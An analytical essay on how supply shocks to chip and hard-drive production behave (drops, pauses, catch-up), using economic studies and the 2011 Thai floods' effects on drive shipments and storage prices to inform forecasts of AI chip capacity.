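# What past chip and hard drive supply shocks say about losing AI chip capacity

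## What shapes can a supply shock take, and how are they told apart?

A supply shock is a sudden change in the amount of a good that its producers can deliver. In 2011, floods in Thailand stopped factories that made hard drives, and an earthquake in Japan stopped a large plant owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars. From 2020 to 2022, carmakers and many other buyers could not get all the chips they ordered. These shocks matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the processors that train and run AI models come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan. Anyone who projects how much computing power AI developers will have in five years is assuming something about whether those factories keep running.

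Projections of AI computing power (compute) are usually curves that rise by a constant factor each year. If the factories were lost to a war or an earthquake, the curve might shift down and then rise at its old rate, stay flat for a while, or dip and later rejoin its original path. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that many AI forecasts leave out such a shock. It cites two estimates of the effect of a war over Taiwan. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The other is that world production of microprocessors would fall back to its level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Because the first estimate is a length of time and the second is a quantity of chips, comparing them requires some definitions and a formula that converts a delay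 into a shortfall.

### How a chip factory loses output

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many copies of a chip. A foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips to other companies' designs. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new production line starts with few wafers and a low yield, and its ramp is the period in which it reaches full volume and normal yield. Leading-edge logic means processor chips made with the most advanced processes available at the time, including AI accelerators, the chips that run AI models. Most car and industrial chips are made with older processes, called mature processes.

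After a shutdown, a fab can process as many wafers as before and still produce fewer working chips, because its yield, the share of chips that work, may be lower. If yield falls from 80% to 60%, for example, customers receive only three quarters as many chips even though wafer output has fully recovered.

### Five shapes

The baseline, B(t), is the path output would have followed without the shock. Nobody can observe it after the shock, so it is always an estimate. If output starts at B₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, then B(t) = B₀·g^t. For example, g = 1.05 means output grows 5% a year, and g = 2 means it doubles every year. The shock comes at time s, and Y(t) is actual output.

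In a level drop, output falls by a fraction d and then grows at the old rate, so it stays below the baseline by that fraction: Y(t) = (1 − d)·B(t) for every t after s. This is a stronger condition than losing a fixed number of units. If the baseline doubles every year and output stays 100 units below it, the shortfall is 25% when the baseline is 400 units, 12.5% at 800 and about 3% at 3,200. For the gap to stay at 25%, the shock must also remove a quarter of everything producers would have added later.

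In a growth pause, output stops growing for a time P and then resumes growing at its old rate: Y(t) = B(s) during the pause and Y(t) = B(t − P) afterwards. Output reaches each later level P later than it would have without the pause. This can happen when the engineers and machine makers who would have built next year's capacity spend the year replacing capacity the industry has just lost.

In a catch-up, output grows faster than the baseline after the shock until it returns to the baseline. If output is a fraction d below the baseline, and the baseline grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap in n years requires output to grow by an average factor of g·(1 − d)^(−1/n) a year. For example, an industry that normally doubles its output each year and has fallen to half its baseline must grow 2.83-fold a year to catch up in two years.

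Make-up requires output to run above the baseline for long enough to replace the units lost during the shock, so that the sum of Y(t) − B(t) over the whole episode is zero. Producers can only do this if they have, or build, capacity they would not otherwise have needed.

A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate: Y(t) = B(s)·h^(t−s), where the new growth factor h differs from the old factor g. If h is less than g, the gap widens without limit.

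The series below show all five for an industry that doubles every year, with a shock just after year 1.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Level drop of 25% | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Growth pause of one year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Catch-up by year 4 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
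| Make-up by year 5 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,800 | 3,400 |
| Slope change, to growth of 1.5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 450 | 675 | 1,013 |

An observer in year 2 cannot tell the level drop from the slope change because output is 300 in both, but by year 5 output in one is more than twice that in the other. The pause, the catch-up and the make-up all start with output of 200, and the catch-up and the make-up are still identical in year 3.

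### When a pause equals a drop

Once a pause of P years has ended, output is B(t − P). With constant growth,

B(t − P) = B₀·g^(t−P) = g^(−P)·B(t).

Output is therefore the baseline multiplied by a constant, which is the definition of a level drop. The size of that drop is

d = 1 − g^(−P),

and solving for P gives

P = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln g.

P, the delay-equivalent of the drop, is how much later output reaches any given level because of the shortfall. The one-year pause in the table is also a level drop of 50%, because the industry doubles every year.

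The faster an industry grows, the shorter the delay that a given percentage drop in output represents. In an industry that grows 5% a year, a 30% drop equals a delay of ln(1/0.7)/ln 1.05, or about 7.3 years. In one that grows 2.25-fold a year, a rate chosen here to stand for AI hardware, the same drop equals a delay of 0.44 years, or a little over 5 months. A one-year pause leaves output 4.8% below trend in the slow industry and 56% below trend in the fast one. If an industry doesn't grow at all, no finite delay corresponds to a drop, because output never returns to its earlier level.

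When a forecaster applies a result from one industry to another that grows at a different rate, the prediction depends on whether the setback is measured as a percentage or as a delay. Suppose a disaster leaves an industry that grows 5% a year 30% below its baseline, which puts it 7.3 years behind. In an industry that grows 2.25-fold a year, a 30% shortfall is a delay of 5 months, while a delay of 7.3 years puts output 99.7% below the baseline. The arithmetic doesn't favour either measure, so the choice has to depend on what held the recovery back. If the shock removed a share of capacity and everyone else kept expanding in proportion, the percentage is the better measure to carry over. If the industry had to wait for buildings, machines and a production ramp-up, the delay is better, because faster growth in demand doesn't speed up construction.

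A pause is equivalent to a level drop only after the pause has ended, and only if growth is constant. While a pause is still under way, the gap keeps growing and reaches 1 − g^(−u) after u years, whereas a level drop appears all at once. Monthly data may show this difference, but yearly data often will not. If an industry that grew 2.25-fold a year slows to 5% growth, the shortfall from a fixed one-year delay eventually shrinks from 56% to 4.8%, while a level drop of 56% stays at 56%.

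### Back to what, and how much of it

Companies that announce a full recovery from a disaster often mean a return to level, which is when output is back to what it was the day before the shock. In a growing industry, that is still below the baseline. By the formula above, a producer that returns to level after one year is 4.8% below the baseline if the baseline grows by 5% a year, and 56% below if it grows 2.25-fold.

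If output returns to its old level and then grows at its old rate, its later path is the same as after a pause in growth. Output that falls to zero for a year before recovering ends up one year behind its earlier trend, as does output that stays flat for a year. A deeper dip means many more units lost but does not lengthen the delay.

That number matters because flow and stock differ. Flow is what producers make in a period, and stock is what buyers have installed that still works. An AI developer's computing power depends on the stock, but factory reports describe the flow. With steady growth and nothing retired, one year's flow is a share 1 − 1/g of the stock at the end of that year, which is 4.8% for the slow industry and 56% for the fast one. These match the earlier figures for a one-year pause, because losing a whole year's flow leaves the stock where it stood a year earlier.

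If the flow returns to its baseline the following year, the missing units stay missing, but the gap they leave in the stock shrinks in percentage terms. With growth of 2.25-fold a year, the gap falls from 56% to 25% after one more year and 11% after two. Only make-up production closes it entirely. In the table above, the catch-up series is back at the baseline by year 4, but its total output from year 0 to year 5 is 5,900 units, compared with 6,300 on the baseline.

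### What economists have found for whole countries

Economists have argued over the same shapes for decades, with national income in the place of chips. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, sort the views on natural disasters into four hypotheses about income per person:

- Creative destruction: demand for replacements, inflowing aid and a push to innovate make the economy grow faster for a time.
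- Build back better: income first suffers, but new equipment replaces old and lifts growth in the long run above what it would have been.
- Recovery to trend: capital and labour are scarce after a disaster and so earn high returns, which draws in money and people until income is back on its earlier path. This is catch-up.
- No recovery: people rebuild homes with money they would otherwise have invested, and no rebound follows. Income may grow again but stays below the baseline, as in a level drop.

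To choose among the four, Hsiang and Jina reconstructed the winds of 6,712 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and calculated each country's yearly exposure. They then estimated how a country's growth depends on the storms of that year and the previous twenty. Because the timing of storms doesn't depend on the economy, they could compare each country with itself in other years. After a storm, income fell relative to the baseline for about fifteen years, then grew at roughly its old rate, with no sign of a rebound by year twenty. This is a level drop that takes about fifteen years to reach its full size.

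A storm at the 90th percentile of the sample lowered income per person by 7.4% two decades later, equivalent to undoing 3.7 years of average development. Growth of about 2% a year would take that long to make up the drop. If growth were 2.25-fold a year, the same 7.4% drop would be a delay of five weeks.

Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but they reshuffled the storm data 10,000 times in each of twelve set-ups, and the reshuffled data almost never produced an effect as large as the real data did. Researchers disagree about which method to use. *Climate Shocks, Cyclones, and Economic Growth* (Bakkensen and Barrage, 2019) applied the competing methods to one data set covering 1970 to 2015 and still got conflicting results. Bakkensen and Barrage's explanation is that comparisons between countries capture the effect of living with cyclone risk, which may lead people to save more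 and so raise growth, while comparisons within a country over time capture the effect of a cyclone strike. The effect of a strike is the relevant one for forecasting what follows the loss of a factory, and both theory and the within-country estimates indicate that its immediate effect is negative. The version published in *The Economic Journal* (Bakkensen and Barrage, 2026) reports mostly modest effects on growth, but these are effects of changes in risk and do not contradict a large loss from a single storm.

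Financial crises show a similar pattern. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found, in a large panel of countries, that output losses from financial crises and some kinds of political crisis are highly persistent, while output partially rebounds after civil wars. *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* (2017), by the same authors, found that output losses are permanent, on average, for all types of recession. The size of the lasting loss is less certain than its direction. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) puts it at 10% for a banking crisis and 5% for a balance of payments crisis, citing their earlier article. Hsiang and Jina cite the same article for losses of 7.5% from banking crises and 4% from currency crises.

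In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov (2010) show that the usual technique for measuring how long a shock lowers output can make a temporary loss look persistent. The technique estimates how output moves from one year to the next, then projects that estimate forward for a decade. This assumes that the effect of a banking crisis fades at the same speed as the effect of any other disturbance to the economy. In a case they constructed, the effect of a crisis vanishes within a year, but the usual technique estimates that it fades by only about 36% a year. They instead estimate the effect at each later date directly. Applied to 99 countries from 1974 to 2001, this method still gave a loss of around 10% from an average banking crisis, with little sign of recovery, so most of the earlier finding of persistent losses holds for banking crises.

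It is unclear how much of this carries over to one industry, because national income is a sum over sectors that can move in opposite directions. Hsiang and Jina note that construction often expands for a year or two after a catastrophe, even though their own estimates show national income falling. *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026) observes that macroeconomic studies of cyclones frequently combine shocks across places and sectors, and such a study cannot show what happened to one kind of factory. Cyclone losses are also far smaller than the loss of most of the world's capacity for a particular product. In Bakkensen and Barrage's data, even a cyclone at the 95th percentile destroys only 2.8% of a country's capital.

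The mechanism also differs. A large part of the case for "no recovery" is that households that rebuild their homes out of savings have less to invest. A chip maker whose customers urgently need supply can usually raise money, but it is limited by machines, trained people and time. A country's loss also need not be the world's, because buyers can turn to producers elsewhere if there are any. The studies of national income do justify requiring evidence before assuming catch-up, but for any particular industry that evidence has to come from the industry's own figures.

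### Reading a shape from an industry's figures

The shape a shock appears to take depends partly on which variable is measured. If a shortage cuts unit sales by 25% and raises the price by 40%, revenue rises by 5%, so revenue data alone would not reveal the shortage. If manufacturers put scarce parts into their largest or fastest products, units can show a level drop even when total capacity or performance is back on its baseline. Prices need particular care in industries where they normally fall. Suppose a good's price has been falling by 30% a year, then a shock doubles it, and a year later it is back at its pre-shock figure. This is a return to level, but the price is still 43% above its baseline. For AI, the variable of most interest is output adjusted for quality, such as total computing performance, which factories seldom report.

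The baseline must come from data that end before the shock. The losses pull down a trend line fitted to the whole period, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Cerra and Saxena describe this problem in estimates of potential output, the level an economy could sustain in normal conditions. After the 2008 crisis, estimates of US potential output fell year after year until they met actual output, so the measured gap closed even though output had never returned to its old path. The revisions also lowered the trend for earlier years, which made most advanced economies appear to have been running far above their potential in 2007, when there were few signs of overheating.

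Using only data from before a shock does not settle which growth trend to extend. In an invented example, an industry produces 100, 150, 225, 270 and 324 units in years 1 to 5, so its growth slows from 50% a year to 20% before a shock hits. One analyst extends the recent growth of 20% a year, and another extends the average over the whole period, 34%.

| Year | Actual output | Baseline at 20% | Shortfall | Baseline at 34% | Shortfall |
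| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 290 | 389 | 25% | 435 | 33% |
| 7 | 420 | 467 | 10% | 583 | 28% |
| 8 | 560 | 560 | none | 782 | 28% |
| 9 | 672 | 672 | none | 1,050 | 36% |

On the 20% baseline, this is a catch-up, complete by year 8. On the 34% baseline, years 7 and 8 look like a level drop of 28%, equivalent to a delay of about 14 months, and by year 9 the widening gap starts to look like a slope change. Choosing between the baselines requires knowing why growth slowed in years 4 and 5. The lower baseline is right if a technology was nearing its limits, but the higher one may be right if the industry merely had two poor years. More data from after the shock would not help, since actual output is the same in both readings.

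Waiting does help avoid other mistakes. In Hsiang and Jina's preferred estimates, the loss five years after a cyclone is less than a quarter of the loss after fifteen, so measuring at five years would have missed most of it. Their estimated loss also shrank when they allowed effects to last for only ten years instead of twenty. Measuring early can also make a catch-up still in progress look like a permanent drop. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009), who studied banking crises, found that even where growth was faster after the crisis than before, making up the lost output took years. For a factory industry, a sensible minimum wait is the time it takes to build and ramp up replacement capacity, because catch-up can't be judged before that capacity could exist. But a longer wait also makes the result depend more on the choice of baseline. The two baselines in the table are 12% apart in year 6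 and 56% apart in year 9.

A longer wait also gives other causes time to affect the same curve. *Is recovery a myth?*, in the Bank of Finland Bulletin, describes the 2008 crisis as a combination of two shapes, a downward shift in the level of output and a lasting decline in its growth, and attributes the slower growth largely to weak productivity. The curve would look the same whether the crisis weakened productivity or productivity was weakening anyway, but anyone using 2008 as a guide to the next crisis needs to know which happened. In an electronics industry, other possible causes of slower growth include a fall in demand, a rival product that takes over the market, and a technology that had begun to improve more slowly before the shock. Dates help separate these causes from the shock, because a slowdown that began before it cannot be its result.

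Hsiang and Jina could average over thousands of storms, so unrelated causes tended to cancel out. A flood or an earthquake that stops one industry is a single event, and the nearest substitute for averaging is a comparison series, such as the output of a similar product or of a competitor whose factories kept running. That comparison also needs correcting, because the competitor picks up orders the damaged company cannot fill and so sells more than it would have without the disaster.

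## Did hard drive output recover after the 2011 Thai floods?

Floods in Thailand in October 2011 cut the industry's hard drive shipments by about 30% in a single quarter. Drive makers restored the lost capacity within about a year, but yearly shipments never regained their 2010 record. The flood accounts for only part of that shortfall, because almost every personal computer (PC) had a hard drive in 2011 and demand for PCs weakened just as the factories recovered.

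### What the flood stopped

Western Digital (2011), then the largest hard drive maker by number of drives, told investors on 19 October that about 40% of the world's drives, and 60% of the company's own, came from Thailand. The company had stopped work there at the start of the previous week and moved much of its equipment to upper floors. Over the weekend of 15 October, water broke through the defences of the Bang Pa-in industrial park and covered the equipment still on the ground floor of the company's plant. The defences at Navanakorn, a park with another Western Digital plant, failed on Monday 17 October. The market research firm IHS iSuppli estimated that about half of Toshiba's drive capacity was also in the flooded areas, CDRinfo reported.

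Drive makers and their suppliers were clustered in a few industrial parks, so one flood hit both. Western Digital's *Form 10-K* (2012), its annual report to US regulators, puts the loss at about 45% of the industry's assembly capacity and most of the industry's supply chain, from mid-October 2011 to February 2012. IHS's November 2011 estimate was lower, at just over 25% of assembly capacity. It covered plants inside the flooded areas, while Western Digital's figure may also include plants that stopped for lack of parts.

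Seagate's Thai plant stayed dry because it stood on high ground, an IHS analyst said in TWICE. But the flood damaged factories at seven of Seagate's ten largest suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Believes HDD Supply Disruption to Continue in 2012*. It stopped much of the precision machining needed for motors, base decks (the metal bodies of the drives) and actuators (the arms that move the reading heads).

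IHS counted shipments by company, in millions of drives, and Semiconductor Digest (2012) published the results:

| Company | Q3 2011 | Q4 2011 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Digital | 57.8 | 28.5 | −51% |
| Hitachi | 31.9 | 17.2 | −46% |
| Toshiba | 22.2 | 19.3 | −13% |
| Samsung | 12.5 | 11.3 | −10% |
| Seagate | 50.8 | 46.9 | −8% |
| Total | 175.2 | 123.3 | −30% |

Whether a company's own plant flooded was a poor guide to how much it lost. Hitachi's drive shipments fell almost as far as Western Digital's, even though the flood did not directly hit Hitachi's drive business. Toshiba lost much less, partly because it raised production in other countries. StorageNewsletter's *Hitachi GST* reports that Hitachi's shipments of laptop drives fell 58%, while its shipments of drives for business servers and storage systems rose 7%.

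Production fell by more than the 30% drop in shipments, because some of the drives sold in the fourth quarter were already in stock. Western Digital's chief executive put industry shipments at about 119 million, slightly below the IHS count, and said that 11 million were made before the flood, according to StorageNewsletter's *WD* (2012). That leaves about 108 million new drives, 39% fewer than the 176 million the company estimated for the previous quarter.

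### How production came back

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*, the water at Bang Pa-in reached 1.8 metres, and Thai Navy divers went in to salvage manufacturing tools. Western Digital's *WD Updates December Quarter Outlook, Reports on Recovery Effort in Thailand* (2011) reports that the park was dry by 17 November, main power returned on 26 November, and one building was making drives again on 30 November, a week ahead of schedule. That was about six and a half weeks after the water came in, and Navanakorn was still under about two feet of water.

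Western Digital's drive assembly was easier to restart than its production of sliders, the tiny blocks that carry a drive's reading and writing heads. The flood had cut off almost 90% of the company's slider supply. Crews removed all the submerged slider equipment from Bang Pa-in to assess, decontaminate and refurbish it, and production resumed there only in late January 2012. Meanwhile the company bought more heads from other firms. It also opened a slider plant in Penang, Malaysia, which began production in the second quarter of 2012.

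In January Western Digital aimed for 60% of its pre-flood volume in the first quarter of 2012, 80% in the second and 100% in the third. By 26 April its executives called the recovery "essentially complete", according to Western Digital's *Q3 2012 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2012) (its fiscal year ends in June). They meant that the company could meet the orders it expected, which is a weaker claim than a return to pre-flood capacity. They expected the industry to sell 155 to 160 million drives in the second quarter, about 10% fewer than in the last quarter before the flood.

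On the same call, they said much of the company's installed capacity was idle. Three months later, Western Digital's *Q4 2012 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2012) records an $80 million charge for aligning production with expected demand, $72 million of it for fixed assets. The company would have had little reason to do this if it were still short of capacity.

### The recovery that forecasters expected

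Many articles about the flood give figures for 2012 that were forecasts, not counts. The table compares IHS's February 2012 forecast for each quarter, published in StorageNewsletter's *HDD High Prices and Short Supplies Lingering* (2012), with what the industry shipped, in millions of drives. The first-quarter shipment figure is an IHS count in StorageNewsletter (2012), the second-quarter figure comes from another research firm, in Trendfocus' *CQ2’13 Quarterly Update* (2013), and the last two are IHS counts in StorageNewsletter's *HDD Market Dips in 4Q12 as PC Demand Falters* (2013).

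| Quarter of 2012 | Forecast in February | Shipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 140 | 145 |
| Second | 160 | 157 |
| Third | 178 | 139 |
| Fourth | 185 | 136 |
| Year | 663 | 577 |

The forecast for the first half of 2012 was almost exact, at 300 million drives against an actual 302 million, but the forecast for the second half was 88 million too high. It predicted that fourth-quarter output would be 49% higher than in the flood-hit fourth quarter of 2011, and the actual increase was 10%.

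Other forecasters made the same mistake. In April 2012 Seagate expected the industry to ship more than 185 million drives in the fourth quarter, according to StorageNewsletter's *Seagate* (2012). The research firm IDC expected growth of 7.7% in 2012 and 9.6% a year until 2016, according to eWeek's *Hard Disk Drive Shipments Decline in 2011* (2012). As late as 27 September, IHS still foresaw a record year for drives in computers and storage systems, CRN's *IHS iSuppli* (2012) reported. A figure of 176 million drives for the third quarter, which would have put shipments above their pre-flood level, also began as a forecast, in Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012).

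These forecasts held while supply limited shipments, but failed once demand became the limit, because the forecasters had assumed there would be enough of it. Trendfocus cut its estimate for the third quarter of 2012 from 164.8 million drives in July to 138 million in October. According to StorageNewsletter's *138 Million HDDs Shipped in 3Q12* (2012), Trendfocus found that the industry had built more drives than it shipped and that manufacturers were reducing production.

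### Company figures after the takeovers

In the second quarter of 2012, IHS had Western Digital "returning to pre-flooding drive shipment levels", in the words of Channel Daily News (2012). The company shipped 71 million drives that quarter, against 57.8 million before the flood. In March, however, it had bought Hitachi's drive business, which shipped 31.9 million drives in the third quarter of 2011. Seagate had likewise taken over Samsung's. Adding the businesses together in every quarter gives a fairer comparison, again in millions:

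| Company | Q3 2011 | Q4 2011 | Q2 2012 | Q2 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Digital with Hitachi | 89.7 | 45.7 | 71 | 59.9 |
| Seagate with Samsung | 63.3 | 58.2 | 66 | 53.9 |
| Toshiba | 22.2 | 19.3 | 20 | 19.6 |

(Toshiba's figure for the second quarter of 2012 is what remains of the industry total.)

On this basis, Western Digital's shipments were still 21% below their pre-flood volume when they appeared to have passed that level. Seagate's were 4% above theirs. Over the following year, shipments fell by 16% at Western Digital and 18% at Seagate. Seagate can serve as a comparison because its plants had not flooded and its suppliers had recovered, so its decline points to a cause that affected the whole industry.

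Western Digital, however, had not regained its lost market share by 2014. Together with Hitachi's hard drive business, which it was taking over, it had 51% of the market before the flood, 45% in mid-2012 and 44% in 2014. Some of the loss reflects the sale of equipment to Toshiba, which regulators required before approving the takeover. The rest is hard to divide between the flood and ordinary competition.

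### Drives against the old level and against a baseline

The yearly totals, in millions of drives, did not return to their pre-flood level. The 2010 total comes from StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022), and the 2011 total is that figure reduced by 4.5%, IDC's estimate of the fall. StorageNewsletter's *WW HDD Shipped Dropped 7% in 2012* gives the 2012 total, and its *564 Million HDDs Shipped in 2014* (2015) gives the totals for the last two years.

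The baseline starts from a forecast Western Digital made three months before the flood. Its *Q4 2011 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2011) forecast that the industry would ship roughly 670 million drives in 2011, after growth of 4% in the year to June. The table extends that growth rate.

| Year | Shipped | Compared with 2010 | Baseline | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 651 | | | |
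| 2011 | 622 | −4% | 670 | 7% |
| 2012 | 579 | −11% | 697 | 17% |
| 2013 | 552 | −15% | 725 | 24% |
| 2014 | 564 | −13% | 754 | 25% |

The small rise of 2014 did not last. Shipments in the first quarter of 2016 were 20% lower than a year earlier, according to StorageNewsletter's *Atrocious WW HDD Market in 1Q16* (2016), and by 2021 the industry was selling 259 million drives a year. Two StorageNewsletter articles mistakenly date the record of 651 million drives to 2012 instead of 2010, which would imply that shipments recovered completely after the floods. Because shipments never returned to their old level, the loss in drives cannot be expressed as an equivalent delay.

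The table shows a shortfall that more than tripled in the three years after the flood, but it assumes that 4% growth would otherwise have continued. There were reasons to doubt that before any factory flooded. In July 2011, Western Digital's chief executive described weaker consumer spending and competition from smartphones and tablets. In October, during the flooding, the company estimated that even with unlimited supply the industry would sell no more drives in the fourth quarter than in the third, and perhaps slightly fewer.

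The mix of drives sold in 2012 also suggests that weak demand caused the year's decline. Trendfocus blamed a weak economy, consumers' preference for tablets, and PC makers who cut their stocks. Shipments of desktop drives fell by about 10%, after adjusting for a change in how Trendfocus classified drives, and shipments of drives for consumer electronics fell by 15%. Shipments of high-capacity drives for data centres rose by 31%. During the shortage, manufacturers might have produced this pattern by putting scarce parts into their most profitable products, but parts were no longer scarce by the second half of the year.

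Flash storage, which keeps data on chips, probably reduced hard drive sales at first mainly through phones and tablets, which used flash and took sales from PCs. In early 2013, Trendfocus expected flash drives to become a sizeable market in business computers only by 2014, and in consumer computers later still. Flash drives explain the decline after 2014 better than they explain the lack of a recovery in 2012.

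The flood may still have contributed to the fall in demand. Drives stayed expensive through 2012, which could have put off some buyers and made flash look cheaper by comparison. Western Digital's president denied in July that prices were affecting demand, but he was arguing against price cuts. We can't tell from the shipment figures how many buyers left because of the price and how many wanted a tablet anyway.

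If the baseline is instead what customers would have bought in a weakening market, output appears to have dipped after the flood and caught up by about the third quarter of 2012. Output was then 139 million drives a quarter, 21% below the pre-flood level, so much of the gap closed because demand fell.

### Storage capacity shipped

Total capacity shipped still grew, because the average drive's capacity kept increasing. The industry shipped 100.9 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) in the second quarter of 2012 and 108.6 a year later, although the number of drives fell by 15%. In 2014 it shipped 528.6 exabytes, 15% more than in 2013.

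Total storage capacity shipped probably recovered somewhat more slowly at first than the number of drives. In a statement reproduced by TechPowerUp (2011), Seagate warned that some manufacturers would stretch scarce components by building lower-capacity drives. The average capacity of Western Digital's drives fell by a few per cent in early 2012 and was back in line with the industry by the middle of the year.

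Total drive capacity sold per quarter had plausibly returned to its pre-flood level by about mid-2012, depending on the size of the drives sold before the flood. The 175 million drives sold in the third quarter of 2011 would have matched the 100.9 exabytes of mid-2012 if they averaged 576 gigabytes each, and the average in mid-2012 was 643 gigabytes. Capacity had certainly recovered by 2014, when the quarterly average was 132 exabytes. To match that, pre-flood drives would have had to average about 750 gigabytes, more than the mid-2012 average.

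The recovery looks weaker when measured against expected growth. In its 2012 annual report, Western Digital expected the amount of data stored to grow by about 33% a year until 2016. Capacity shipped on hard drives grew by only 8% in the year to mid-2013, which left it 19% below where 33% growth from mid-2012 would have taken it. The comparison is rough, because people also store data on other media. From 2014 to 2021, growth in capacity shipped averaged 14% a year. This looks like a lasting fall in the growth rate, but some of it was due to the weak PC market and slower technical progress rather than flood damage to factories. Trendfocus noted in early 2013 that the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk was no longer rising as it used to.

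### Did the missing drives arrive later?

In December 2011, Western Digital estimated demand for that quarter at 170 to 180 million drives. Shipments were 123 million, which left 47 to 57 million orders unfilled. In the first half of 2012, shipments were 24 million lower than a year earlier. The combined shortfall was 70 to 80 million drives, a little under half of a normal quarter's output.

Both large manufacturers expected to supply many of the drives lost to the floods later. Seagate predicted in January 2012 that the industry would fall 150 million drives short of demand that year, and Western Digital's chief executive thought that unmet orders and empty warehouses would keep supply tight into 2013. Making up the lost drives would have required output above the baseline, but no quarter of 2012 exceeded any baseline near the pre-flood level.

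If underlying demand had already dropped to 139 million drives a quarter by January 2012, output in the first half of the year was 24 million above it, enough to replace at most about half of the fourth-quarter loss. The true figure is probably smaller, because a fall in demand from 170 million to 139 million within one quarter is steep. Some restocking did take place, as Trendfocus identified a "shipment bubble" in drives for business systems in the first half of the year, which burst in the third quarter.

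One reason so few of these orders came back may be that most people who wanted a PC had already got one. Evertiq's *Notebook HDD may recover by 1Q12* (2011) reports that the research firm DRAMeXchange estimated the flood reduced PC shipments by only about 4 million in the fourth quarter of 2011. Desktop PCs made up around 80% of that loss. PC makers had entered the shortage with extra drives in stock, because the Japanese earthquake that March had made them nervous about supply. In the second half of 2012 PC sales were falling, so they reduced those stocks rather than rebuilding them, even though drives were plentiful again.

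## Did the price of hard drive storage return to its trend?

The price per gigabyte of hard drive storage took about two years to return to its pre-flood level, and it never returned to its earlier trend. The floods caused the jump in prices in late 2011 and part of the delay that followed. They are a poor explanation for the slower price declines since then, because hard drive technology had begun to improve more slowly before the floods.

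Drive shipments fall both when factories stop and when demand weakens. Prices help distinguish the two, because lost supply raises them and weak demand lowers them. The price per gigabyte also reflects improvements that a count of drives misses. If the average drive doubles in capacity and sells for the same price, the price per gigabyte halves even if manufacturers ship no more drives.

The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage fall in the price of hard drive storage per gigabyte. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* traces the name to a 2005 magazine interview with Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. The original "law" was about density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. The magazine expected density to more than double every two years. If the cost of making a disk stays the same, doubling its density in two years lowers the price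 per gigabyte by 29% a year.

Other writers use the name for faster trends. David Rosenthal, an engineer who writes about long-term storage on the DSHR blog, recalls that in early 2011 people treated a fall of 30% to 40% a year as a law of nature. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) says density doubles about every 12 months, which is a Kryder rate of 50%. Over five years, a price of $1 falls to 18 cents at 29% a year and to 3 cents at 50%, so any claim that prices are above their trend depends heavily on the rate chosen.

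### An estimate of two years

In the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen argues that the floods set storage prices back by about two years and that prices did not then catch up to their earlier trend. Branwen assumes that prices normally halve every year. He bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, so the same capacity should have cost about $25 a year later, but it cost about $100. At the assumed rate, a fall from $100 to $25 would take two years.

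There are two reasons to treat that figure with caution. March 2012 was only five months after the floods, when drives were still scarce, so the estimate measures the shortage near its worst. The starting price was also unusually low, which makes the setback look bigger. It works out at 3.4 cents a gigabyte, while Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, was still paying 4.4 cents six months later.

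Branwen's claim that prices did not catch up with their earlier trend is better supported, because he tested it with dated predictions. In August 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $150. He predicted that prices would resume halving from that level without returning to the earlier trend, which is the pattern of a growth pause.

| Date | Gigabytes per dollar, predicted | Gigabytes per dollar, found | Price compared with prediction |
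| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 19% higher |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 72% higher |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 | 79% higher |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 139% higher |

All four predictions were too optimistic, by a growing margin. Prices fell about 22% a year from August 2012 to August 2014, less than half the 50% he had assumed. If the decline had only paused, prices would have stayed a constant percentage above the old trend, but the gap kept widening. Either the decline had slowed permanently, or yearly halving had been the wrong baseline from the start.

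### What Backblaze paid

*Farming Hard Drives* reports that Backblaze paid 4.4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011. By November, the price of its usual 3-terabyte Hitachi drive had risen from about $130 to $249. Backblaze switched to other manufacturers, took drives out of external cases because external drives had become cheaper than internal ones, and asked friends and customers to buy drives for it. Even so, its average cost peaked at 6.4 cents a gigabyte, 45% above the pre-flood price, and did not return to 4.4 cents until September 2013.

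Backblaze caused some of the delay itself by moving to 4-terabyte drives in October 2012, since a new, larger size costs more per gigabyte at first. Over the two years it spent $2.31 million on drives, 30% more than the $1.78 million it estimates it would have spent if prices had kept falling at close to their historical rate.

Later Backblaze figures, which Branwen quotes, show its average price falling 45% from January 2009 to January 2011 (about 26% a year) and 26% from January 2015 to January 2017 (about 14% a year). The decline slowed, but even before the floods the price was far from halving every year.

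The next table projects the September 2011 price of 4.4 cents to September 2013 at five rates and compares the results with what Backblaze paid that month, which was again 4.4 cents.

| Assumed yearly fall | Trend price, September 2013 | Actual price above trend by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% (Backblaze, 2015–2017) | 3.3 cents | 35% |
| 20% (industry projection) | 2.8 cents | 56% |
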